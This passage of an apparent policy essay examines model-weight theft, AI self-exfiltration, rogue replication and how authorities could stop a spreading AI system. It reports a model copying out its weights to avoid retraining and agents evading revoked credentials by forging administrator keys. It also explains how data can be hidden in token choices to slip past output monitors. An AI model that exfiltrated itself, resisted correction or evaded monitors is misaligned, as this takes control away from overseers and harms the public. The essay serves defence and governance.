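A developer can also try to catch the copy as it leaves. Weights are unusually bulky for something so valuable. A terabyte would take about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls these controls "preliminary" and says the company expects to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

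The limit can't be zero, because a model that serves customers has to send them answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. An intruder who took over all of that traffic could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day. Customers would notice if every answer turned into gibberish, so a careful intruder would hide the weights inside answers that look normal.

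To do this, the intruder exploits the way a model generates text. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the server uses random numbers to pick one. Where two tokens are about equally likely, an intruder can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and the sentence reads well either way.

The defence is to make the randomness repeatable. The server generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a trusted second computer uses the same seed to work out which token the server should have sent. An intruder who is hiding data must sometimes send a different token.

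Honest servers also produce mismatches, because small rounding differences between machines can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens in honest traffic from four models. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

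Rinberg and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how likely each mismatch was to be innocent. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, they cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which is a large difference for a company that checks billions of tokens.

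Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple version of that detector, which raises an alarm at the first token it classifies as dangerous. Over streams of 250 answers, it raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest ones. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. A score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and can fall when an answer doesn't. A score of 200 triggers the alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to be at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as the prompts and software stay like those used to set it up. In the tests, the method raised no false alarms and typically caught the intruder who lacked the seed within 6 to 14 answers.

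An intruder who knows the seed can do better by altering only the closest choices. The monitor detected this on one Qwen model at 0.026 bits per token, but failed to detect it within 250 answers on another at 0.030 bits per token.

Hiding weights in a model's answers would be a very slow way to steal a large model. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day is roughly 250 billion tokens. Even if every answer carried hidden data at 0.030 bits per token, removing one terabyte would take almost three years, and by then the model might not be worth having.

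A small secret would take far fewer tokens than the weights. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. The European Code sensibly has developers encrypt stored weights, but a thief who has already copied the encrypted file by another route may need only the key to use them.

Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a fast theft could finish before anyone responds, for instance if 10,000 servers each leaked one ten-thousandth of the weights. Checking answers also doesn't protect backups or stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

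Like the hidden transmitters in cars, these measures have to be in place before the theft. A transmitter keeps reporting the car's location after the thief drives away, but a check on outgoing data works only while the data is leaving. It may identify the server that leaked and the account that received the answers, but it can't track the copy after that. A developer can't count on the weights to report their own location either, because they are only data and the thief chooses the software that runs them. Limits and checks on outgoing data are a form of interdiction, and they seem more promising than any current way of finding a copy afterwards.

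### What developers have to record and report

Few rules ask for an inventory, and those that do are voluntary. Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Code or by other means. The Code's chairs write in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the relevant part, that they drafted it with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Britain's voluntary code on AI cyber security covers many more organisations. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists a "comprehensive inventory of assets" and proportionate protection for weights among that code's requirements.

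American state laws focus on published safety plans. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. They can decide whether that includes keeping a list of copies. From January 2028, Illinois will require plans that cover weight security, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

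Company frameworks don't clearly fill the gap. Anthropic's announcement for Claude Opus 4 refers to more than 100 security controls and describes several, but it doesn't mention an inventory.

The rules on reporting a theft differ more:

| Rule | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Code | After a serious breach involving its model, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
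| California SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours |

The European deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That condition is separate from the law's much higher threshold for catastrophic risk.

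New York's law was broader when first signed, covering theft or "escape" of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the amended wording, which requires death or injury. California's legislators made a similar change while SB 53 was still a bill, narrowing certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's 72 hours can start once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

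There is a reasonable case for the injury requirement, because the state definitions also cover unauthorised access to weights. Without it, a developer might have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. But the requirement is badly timed for later apprehension, because usually nobody has been hurt in the first days after a theft, when there may still be logs to save, accounts to freeze and only one copy to find. If someone is hurt a year later, the developer first has to discover that its stolen model was responsible, which is the hardest thing to establish.

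A federal bill, which is not law, would drop the injury requirement. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any unauthorised access to a leading model's weights, or removal of them, as a critical safety incident. A middle course would require quick reports of confirmed or strongly suspected copying, whether or not anyone was injured, but not of access alone.

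Who receives the report also matters. European reports go to the Commission's AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, and California's go to its Office of Emergency Services. Companies that host models and rent out chips are best placed to spot a copy, but they can't check for a stolen checkpoint unless someone sends them its hash or a few of its secret questions.

### Copies that answer no outside questions

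Most of these methods assume that investigators can access the copy. If a thief runs it on private machines and lets nobody else use it, investigators have no file to hash and cannot query the model. The developer's inventory may still show which checkpoint is missing, but investigators need a reason to search a particular building. That reason has to come from something other than the weights, such as chip records, a large unexplained purchase, or an informant.

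A private copy that works as an agent leaves some traces outside, because its victims see its commands. A victim might be able to leave one of the secret questions in a file the agent is likely to read, and watch for the expected answer. This is speculative, and it would work only if the developer shared the question in time and the agent responded where the victim could see it.

A thief who only wants to keep the weights for later doesn't need to run them. An encrypted copy can be stored on a one-terabyte disk that fits in a pocket, and while stored it uses no AI chips, sends no network traffic and produces no output.

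## Where stolen weights differ from a stolen car

The owner of a stolen car notices that it is missing and calls the police. A thief who steals model weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not learn of the theft until the copy turns up, if it ever does.

Police already struggle to trace drivers who flee in stolen cars, because the license plate identifies the victim. Stolen weights present the same problem and cast doubt on three of the six assumptions: that an identifier leads to someone the authorities can hold to account, that what was stolen remains a single object, and that later capture ends the matter and deters others. The few publicly known leaks and thefts help test all three.

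### How Meta's LLaMA weights spread

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model shared only with researchers it approved case by case. Early the next month someone using the name "llamanon" posted two versions of it on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). The larger version had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 GB, which fits on an ordinary external disk.

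The post linked to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A torrent has no central server to switch off, and the sharing can continue after the original poster leaves. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that somebody proposed adding it to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The poster had announced this leak, so nobody had to investigate to discover it. Finding the source was harder. Meta didn't deny the leak, and in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* it said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The poster may have been an approved researcher or may have got the files from one. If the files had passed through several hands, identifying "llamanon" wouldn't have revealed who first leaked them.

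Meta then tried to slow the spread by asking GitHub, in a notice dated 20 March, to remove a project called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to 403 linked projects. The notice also covered projects "facilitating" downloads, so 403 is not a count of recovered copies of the model. Removing those projects did not affect the copies people already had.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution and use (US Senate, 2023). The list of approved researchers was Meta's closest equivalent to a vehicle register. It could show who had received the weights from Meta, but nobody had a list of the people who downloaded them from 4chan.

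### The Mistral leak

Around 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* describes how people worked out where the model came from. It performed unusually well and used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a compressed Mistral model.

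Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee. With only a few early customers, the company might have found the source just by asking them.

Mistral therefore did better than Meta at identifying the source, but it recovered nothing, apparently by choice. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. By then somebody had posted an uncompressed version, so a hash of the leaked file would no longer have matched every copy.

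Both companies had chosen to give the weights to outsiders, and neither had much to lose. Mensch called the leaked model old, and Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, that July. The theft of a closely guarded model would worry its developer more, and the thief would have more reason to keep quiet.

### Thefts disclosed since then

The best-documented recent theft was of documents about AI, not weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages included designs for Google's AI chips. While still at Google, Ding started a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Police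 arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected.

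Other people have used or imitated a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor (Davies, 2026, Euronews). Anthropic still held the weights, so it could cut off their access.

In September, American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers (Rozen and Vicens, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among their targets.

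| Case | What got out | Source or suspect | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Full weights | A pseudonym | Spread by torrent |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights | An employee of a customer | Mistral left them online |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents | A convicted engineer | Unclear who else has them |
| Mistral, 2026 | Code and training data | A named hacking group | The thieves threatened to publish them |
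| Mythos, 2026 | Use of the model | Members of a private forum | No copy of the weights to recover |
| Distillation, 2026 | The model's answers | Six Chinese companies | No copy of the weights to recover |

In most of these cases somebody identified a person or group, but there is no sign that anyone recovered all the copies. The table contains no theft of a leading developer's closely guarded weights, and no such theft seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring. Several of these cases came to light because the people responsible published or tried to sell what they had taken, so a thief who did neither might never appear in such a table.

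### Who would steal weights

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how to protect weights against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded national operations. Their methods range from tricking an employee to taking over the site with soldiers. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of RAND's work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports 38 methods in nine categories, including running unauthorised code and using compromised credentials.

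Later assessments suggest that the threat is growing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) argues that thieves have more reason to steal weights as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop, and that heavy compression leaves them less data to smuggle out.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also worry about employees who would publish weights because they believe everyone should have them. They think companies can realistically defend against such insiders and against well-resourced terrorist groups, but not against the most capable states. Keeping those states out could take years and force companies to remove many foreign researchers.

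Insiders may also seek something other than weights. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports an allegation that an engineer hid a recorder in toilet paper behind a television at OpenAI.

The thief's motive greatly affects later apprehension. If an employee publishes the weights on principle, the developer will probably hear about it within hours, but strangers will already have copies. A spy agency would more likely keep the weights secret, so there may be only a few copies. But the developer might not know about them, and even if it did, police couldn't seize them. Criminals who want to sell the weights have to tell potential buyers about them, which gives investigators a chance to find the sellers before the copies spread.

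### What recovery can mean for a file

When police return a stolen car to its owner, the thief no longer has it. A developer whose weights have been copied still has them, so it needs every stolen copy destroyed and some way to know that none is left.

Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding any particular copy, and each search is independent. Their chance of finding every copy is 59% if there are five and 12% if there are twenty. Real searches aren't independent, since a seized computer might contain records of where the other copies went. But a careful thief would probably hide the spare copies better than the one in use. Even if investigators did find every copy, they would have no way to confirm that none were left.

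Hendrycks and colleagues consider weights "irreversibly proliferated" once they are public. They think the public release of a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because release would let terrorists use it.

Developers can still aim for something less than full recovery. If a thief has an encrypted file but not the key, the developer can re-encrypt its own copies under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen file should then be useless. If a few people hold readable copies, stopping them from publishing may do more good than seizing one of their computers.

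Some stolen models also lose value over time. A thief who wants to compete with the developer will have an outdated product within a year or two. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

### Naming a thief who still has the weights

An owner-onus rule wouldn't help here, because a model fingerprint leads police to the developer, and the developer doesn't know who has the weights now. Sending the thief a notice requires knowing who the thief is, and a thief in another country can ignore it.

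Attribution can still be useful if recovery is impossible. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik (*USA*, 2026). In August a judge overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September the court sentenced Ding to a year in prison. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

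The judge found that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors had proved who copied the files, but not that he did it for a state. The same uncertainty could matter a great deal after a theft of weights, because a government deciding how to respond would want to know whether an ambitious engineer or a foreign intelligence service had taken them.

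Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are abroad, as Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains. In February 2026, the United States therefore began using sanctions under a law on trade-secret theft. The first case concerned hacking tools, which are as easy to copy as weights. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that some of the targets were based in Russia and the United Arab Emirates.

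In October the State Department used the same law against Ding's company and four Chinese entities connected with its funding. One was MiraclePlus, a venture capital firm that had bought a stake in the company, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

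Penalties like these could make investors more careful about funding a company that boasts of having a competitor's technology. They would matter much less to an intelligence agency, which doesn't need American investors. The penalties also came more than four years after Ding began copying files, and they don't delete the copies. Police who arrest a car thief months later may still recover the car.

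### A stolen model still needs chips and money

Whoever has the weights still needs hardware to run them, and chip and customer records might lead investigators to that hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on this point. They propose that chips should need regular authorisation to keep working, so that a smuggled chip would eventually shut down. They also expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centres.

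This is most convincing for a large operation. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as an electric shower, and nobody would notice it on an office building's power bill. Ten thousand such servers would draw about 100 megawatts, so the operator would need a major grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellite images could show a site like that, but they wouldn't show a lone server in a basement.

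Investigators may find a stolen model more easily through its customers than through its electricity use. A thief who sells access to the model has to let strangers use it, and one of them could ask it the developer's secret questions. A start-up has to explain to investors why its technology is so good, as Ding did. But these leads depend on the thief wanting to make money from the model. A state can use a stolen model for military planning without advertising it, and a small group planning an attack might need only one copy.

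### Marking each recipient's copy

Developers who share weights with outsiders can give each recipient a slightly different copy. They could train each copy to answer a different set of secret questions, or encode a number in small changes to the weights. Ten binary digits are enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the number and looks up who received that copy.

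Giving each copy its own mark could have helped Meta in 2023, as long as the mark survived any changes people made to the file. It can also help with models that a company keeps in-house. If each data centre's copy had its own mark, a leaked copy would show which site to investigate, and staff there would know that the company could trace a leak to their site.

The mark identifies whose copy was leaked, but not always who leaked it. If a hacker steals the weights from an approved researcher's computer, the mark leads to the researcher, who is another victim. Two dishonest recipients could also compare their copies, find the differences and try to remove them. Even after the developer identifies the leaker, it still doesn't know where all the later copies are.

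Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a different kind of mark. A developer could announce, truthfully or not, that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, so anyone who uses a stolen copy would risk attack. This resembles LoJack, which deterred thieves because they couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter. But a thief who keeps the model offline has less to fear. A real backdoor would also endanger the developer's customers if somebody else found it.

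### A human thief and a model that copied itself

A model may also copy its own weights out, without a human thief. The file would be just as hard to recover, but investigators would have different people to question and different ways to deter the next case.

Punishment threatens things human thieves care about, such as their freedom, their careers and their companies' access to investors, though many will think they won't get caught. Nobody knows whether threats of punishment would deter a model. In the experiments with Claude 3 Opus described earlier, the model was far more likely to copy out its weights when it expected its developer to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. This suggests that some threats could make a model more likely to leave, although the experiments didn't test punishment for leaving. For now it makes more sense to deter developers from guarding their models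 poorly, for example by making them pay for the damage if one escapes.

Police can question a suspected thief, who might know the password to a hidden disk or the name of the buyer. The suspect may refuse to answer or may trade information for a lighter sentence. Police can't replay the burglary, but if a model has copied itself, the developer still has the original and can put it back in the same situation many times, read its reasoning and see which machines it tends to choose. But the original won't know what happened to the copy after it left, and investigators can't simply trust its answers.

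The developer of an escaped model can also contribute more than a theft victim, because its logs may record the escape. According to the German broadcaster DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said after the July 2026 intrusion that the company had suspected a leading AI developer might be the source because the agent was so sophisticated. That suspicion was correct, and only a few companies could have built such an agent.

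The same reasoning would mislead investigators if a thief were running a stolen copy. They would trace the agent's abilities to the developer, which could search all its logs and honestly report that it had not run the agent. Everyone would at least learn from that report, perhaps for the first time, that the weights had probably got out.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

Stolen weights, unlike a stolen car, can be copied, so investigators can't assume they are looking for a single object. Registration and fingerprinting don't prevent copying. Investigators might sometimes contain a theft by acting before the thief makes more copies, but they have to find the first copy quickly to do so, which removes most of the argument for waiting.

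The assumption that an identifier leads to someone accountable holds only partly for stolen weights. A fingerprint alone identifies only the developer they were stolen from. Investigators can sometimes trace a copy marked for one recipient to the person who leaked it or the computer it came from, and a thief who needs customers or investors may leave more ordinary evidence. Neither helps much if a state quietly takes the weights from the developer's own machines.

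Catching the thief later doesn't solve the problem, because copies of the weights can remain after the arrest. The prospect of arrest may still deter employees and companies with something to lose, if the authorities catch thieves often enough. The case for tracing therefore rests on catching thieves, and a developer shouldn't let a theft happen in the hope of getting the weights back.

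## When waiting is acceptable and when an AI system must be stopped at once

Police let a fleeing driver go when they expect a chase to do more harm than the driver will do before they catch up. The same rule can cover an AI system:

wait if expected harm of waiting < expected harm of stopping now

Waiting gives the driver or AI system time to do damage, and the damage may continue if nobody ever finds them. An immediate stop can also do damage, and more may follow if it fails.

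Waiting is clearly better when a driver flees a stop for a broken tail light, because American police chases kill about one person for every 160 pursuits and the driver will probably do no harm before morning. Waiting is harder to justify for an AI system that can copy itself, because each hour of delay makes it less likely that anyone will find every copy.

### How copying changes the sum

If the number of copies of an AI system doubles every T days, one copy becomes 2^(t/T) copies after t days. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to connect its agents with the attack they had begun. Those agents weren't spreading copies of themselves, but if a hypothetical system did so for 11 days, doubling every two days, one copy would become about 45.

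Suppose also that investigators have a 95% chance of finding any particular copy, and that each search is independent. Their chance of finding all 45 is 0.95^45, or about 10%. A car that has been gone for 11 days is still one car, so at the same success rate the police would have a 95% chance of finding it. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Copies after 11 days | Chance of finding every copy |
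|---|---|---|
| No copying (a car) | 1 | 95% |
| 11 days | 2 | 90% |
| 5 days | About 5 | 77% |
| 3 days | About 13 | 51% |
| 2 days | About 45 | 10% |
| 1 day | 2,048 | Effectively zero |

To have a 90% chance of finding all 45 copies, investigators would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one. If the chance of finding each copy were 95%, they would miss about two on average, and those two could start doubling again. Removing 95% of the copies would leave a twentieth of the population, which would return to its earlier size after 4.3 doublings. At one doubling every two days, that would take less than nine days.

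Nobody knows the real doubling time. The Anthropic researchers who tested small models on TV boxes expected doubling to take days, while Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy under easy conditions. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become 1,024 over a ten-hour night. Growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable machines, so the formula is unreliable for large populations but more reliable at the start, when there are few copies and they are easiest to stop.

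Gruetzemacher calls this early period the "self-exfiltration window", when the system has escaped but still depends on machines that responders can identify and hasn't yet set up backups.

### When finding one copy helps to find the others

The 10% figure assumes the searches are independent, but a seized machine may hold a list of the other copies. If investigators have a 50% chance of getting a complete list, and the list leads them to every copy, their chance of finding all 45 rises to about 55%.

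Uneven hiding places have the opposite effect. Suppose investigators have a 99.6% chance of finding each of 42 copies, but only a 30% chance of finding each of the other three. The average is still about 95%, but the chance of finding all 45 falls to about 2%.

A long delay could leave investigators with copies that are more numerous, more varied and harder to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which are better at evading detection or making money would gradually replace the others. Copies with identical weights would need some other variation to evolve this way, which their instructions, notes and locations could provide.

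Responders still have one good reason to wait, which is that watching a known copy may reveal where the others are. A tracker once led police in a similar way to a place where thieves dumped stolen cars. While they watched, responders would have to stop that copy from spreading, perhaps by blocking transfers large enough to carry weights while letting short messages through. The copy could still do harm with a short message, so this approach suits a weak system better than a dangerous one.

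### Could authorities shut down a replicating population?

The 95% in the example may be far too high. In November 2024 Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves, acquire computing power and evade shutdown. They found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, but people at METR disagreed about whether authorities could find and shut down a population of these agents.

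The optimistic argument is that a large population of agents can't stay hidden. To grow, they have to earn money and buy computing power, and the more work they do, the more traces they leave. Governments may struggle to prevent online fraud, but they could make it much harder to spend the proceeds on AI chips.

In a pessimistic scenario, AI agents could pay people to buy untracked gaming graphics cards in shops, rent machines through a sham start-up, or run small clusters in ordinary offices. They could also split into hundreds of separate cells with different security habits, so that finding one cell wouldn't expose the others. Police have rarely eliminated criminal hacking networks completely, despite much effort.

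These arguments are more compatible than they look. Authorities might keep the number of agents small by controlling most of the chip supply, but never eliminate them all. That could be tolerable if the agents are no more capable than ordinary criminals, but not if one copy can help someone build a weapon.

Later work tends to be more pessimistic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which the system has reached only a few easily found data centres, but warns that tracking it down could also be "effectively impossible". *The Closing Window* classes the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere the copies might be.

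None of these works reports an attempt to shut down a real population of replicating agents, so the dispute rests on arguments and analogies. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, because stopping the first copy quickly wastes only a little effort if the optimists are right, and may be the only chance to stop the agents if the optimists are wrong.

### Ways to stop a system, and what they miss

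The available measures range from pausing one test to disrupting the whole internet:

| Measure | Who can order it | Who else it harms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | The operator | Staff who lose work | Copies on other machines |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Other users of the same account | An agent with another way in |
| Cut off a data centre | Its owner, or perhaps a court | Its other customers | Copies elsewhere |
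| Refuse to renew chip licences | Nobody yet | Everyone using those chips | Chips without the mechanism |
| Shut down the internet | Nobody acting alone | Almost everyone | Copies that are already running |

**Pausing and revoking credentials.** Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff still have to judge whether a severe alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation matters because staff correctly traced an alert in June and still let the run continue. OpenAI has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

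Revoking credentials stops an agent from using accounts it has taken over. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works by blocking the credentials an agent needs. But when OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July, the agents rebuilt their message board using requests that didn't need a login. They later stole a signing key and forged new administrator credentials.

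Cutting off a data centre is technically fairly simple if the AI system runs only there, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out. The owner can disconnect the network or the power without the system's cooperation. Disconnecting the network first may be better, because it stops the system from spreading but leaves the machines on for investigators, who could lose whatever is in working memory if the power went off.

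In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. For example, a chip might check for a signed licence every week and stop working if nobody had renewed it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need stronger protection against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

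Such a licence could stop chips that investigators can't find. But if they don't know which chips the system is using, they would have to refuse renewal to a whole group of owners, most of them innocent. A refusal also takes effect only when the current licence expires. A copy on a chip with six days left could keep running for six days, and if it doubled every two days it would become eight copies. Shorter licences reduce that delay but make it more likely that a fault in the licensing system would stop legitimate work. Licences also wouldn't stop older chips or ordinary laptops.

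*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. It covers three drastic options that might have global reach at short notice.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the whole contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres might be similarly protected. The pulses could also cripple the power grid that people need to respond, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

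Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. One approach is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most name lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites.

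The last option is to release software that competes with the rogue AI for computing power or hunts it down. Vermeer regards this as speculative, and the released software could get out of control too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable and that prevention is far more important. An internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without the internet to coordinate their work.

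### Who may order a stop

An operator can switch off its own machines, but it is much less clear who can make an unwilling operator do so, or who can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI laws, policies and frameworks and finds binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. No American law specific to AI gives the government power to halt a running system. The EU's AI Act requires companies using high-risk systems to suspend them if they have reason to think there is a serious risk, although those duties don't apply yet. Perez criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

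The American government improvised on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the newest versions from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable returned on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block a known way around its safeguards.

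The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled the models and complied. It would have had no effect on a stolen copy. Its legal basis was uncertain, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export-control law unprecedented.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the episode shows the need for a proper procedure with intermediate steps. The congressman's proposed solution is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still a bill. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate action after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and disobeying it could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.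 The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would let investigators trace the incident after the model was stopped.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which Lieu uses as the main argument for the bill, because it began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the text.

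The bill also applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so it wouldn't cover a thief or a hospital whose server had picked up a copy. The closest precedents for stopping a system on such computers are emergency court orders against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. American courts issued such orders against the Waledac botnet in 2010 and Coreflood in 2011. Investigators first had to identify the infrastructure to disrupt, but a population of agents that can each plan for themselves may have no central server to seize.

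### What the emergency plans recommend

In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write down who escalates an incident and how, practise the procedure regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider making companies report incidents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly meets the first recommendation, but only within one company.

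People have also begun practicing in government simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants acted as the US National Security Council and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Gruetzemacher's 2026 plan separates accidents from deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as many AI systems setting one another off faster than people can react, it recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices crash. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. If an AI is actively resisting, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each authorised by more senior people, and keep each step in place until they had confirmed that it worked.

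The distinction is sensible, but responders may not know which kind of incident they have. In July, OpenAI's agents were both trying to pass a test and evading its controls. If a plan requires senior approval for the second kind, officials could use up the self-exfiltration window arguing about the AI's intentions. It would be safer to make the early, less disruptive steps automatic in both cases and require approval only for steps that could hurt the public, such as shutting down networks or power. At its lowest level, Gruetzemacher's framework already allows measures as large as isolating a single data centre.

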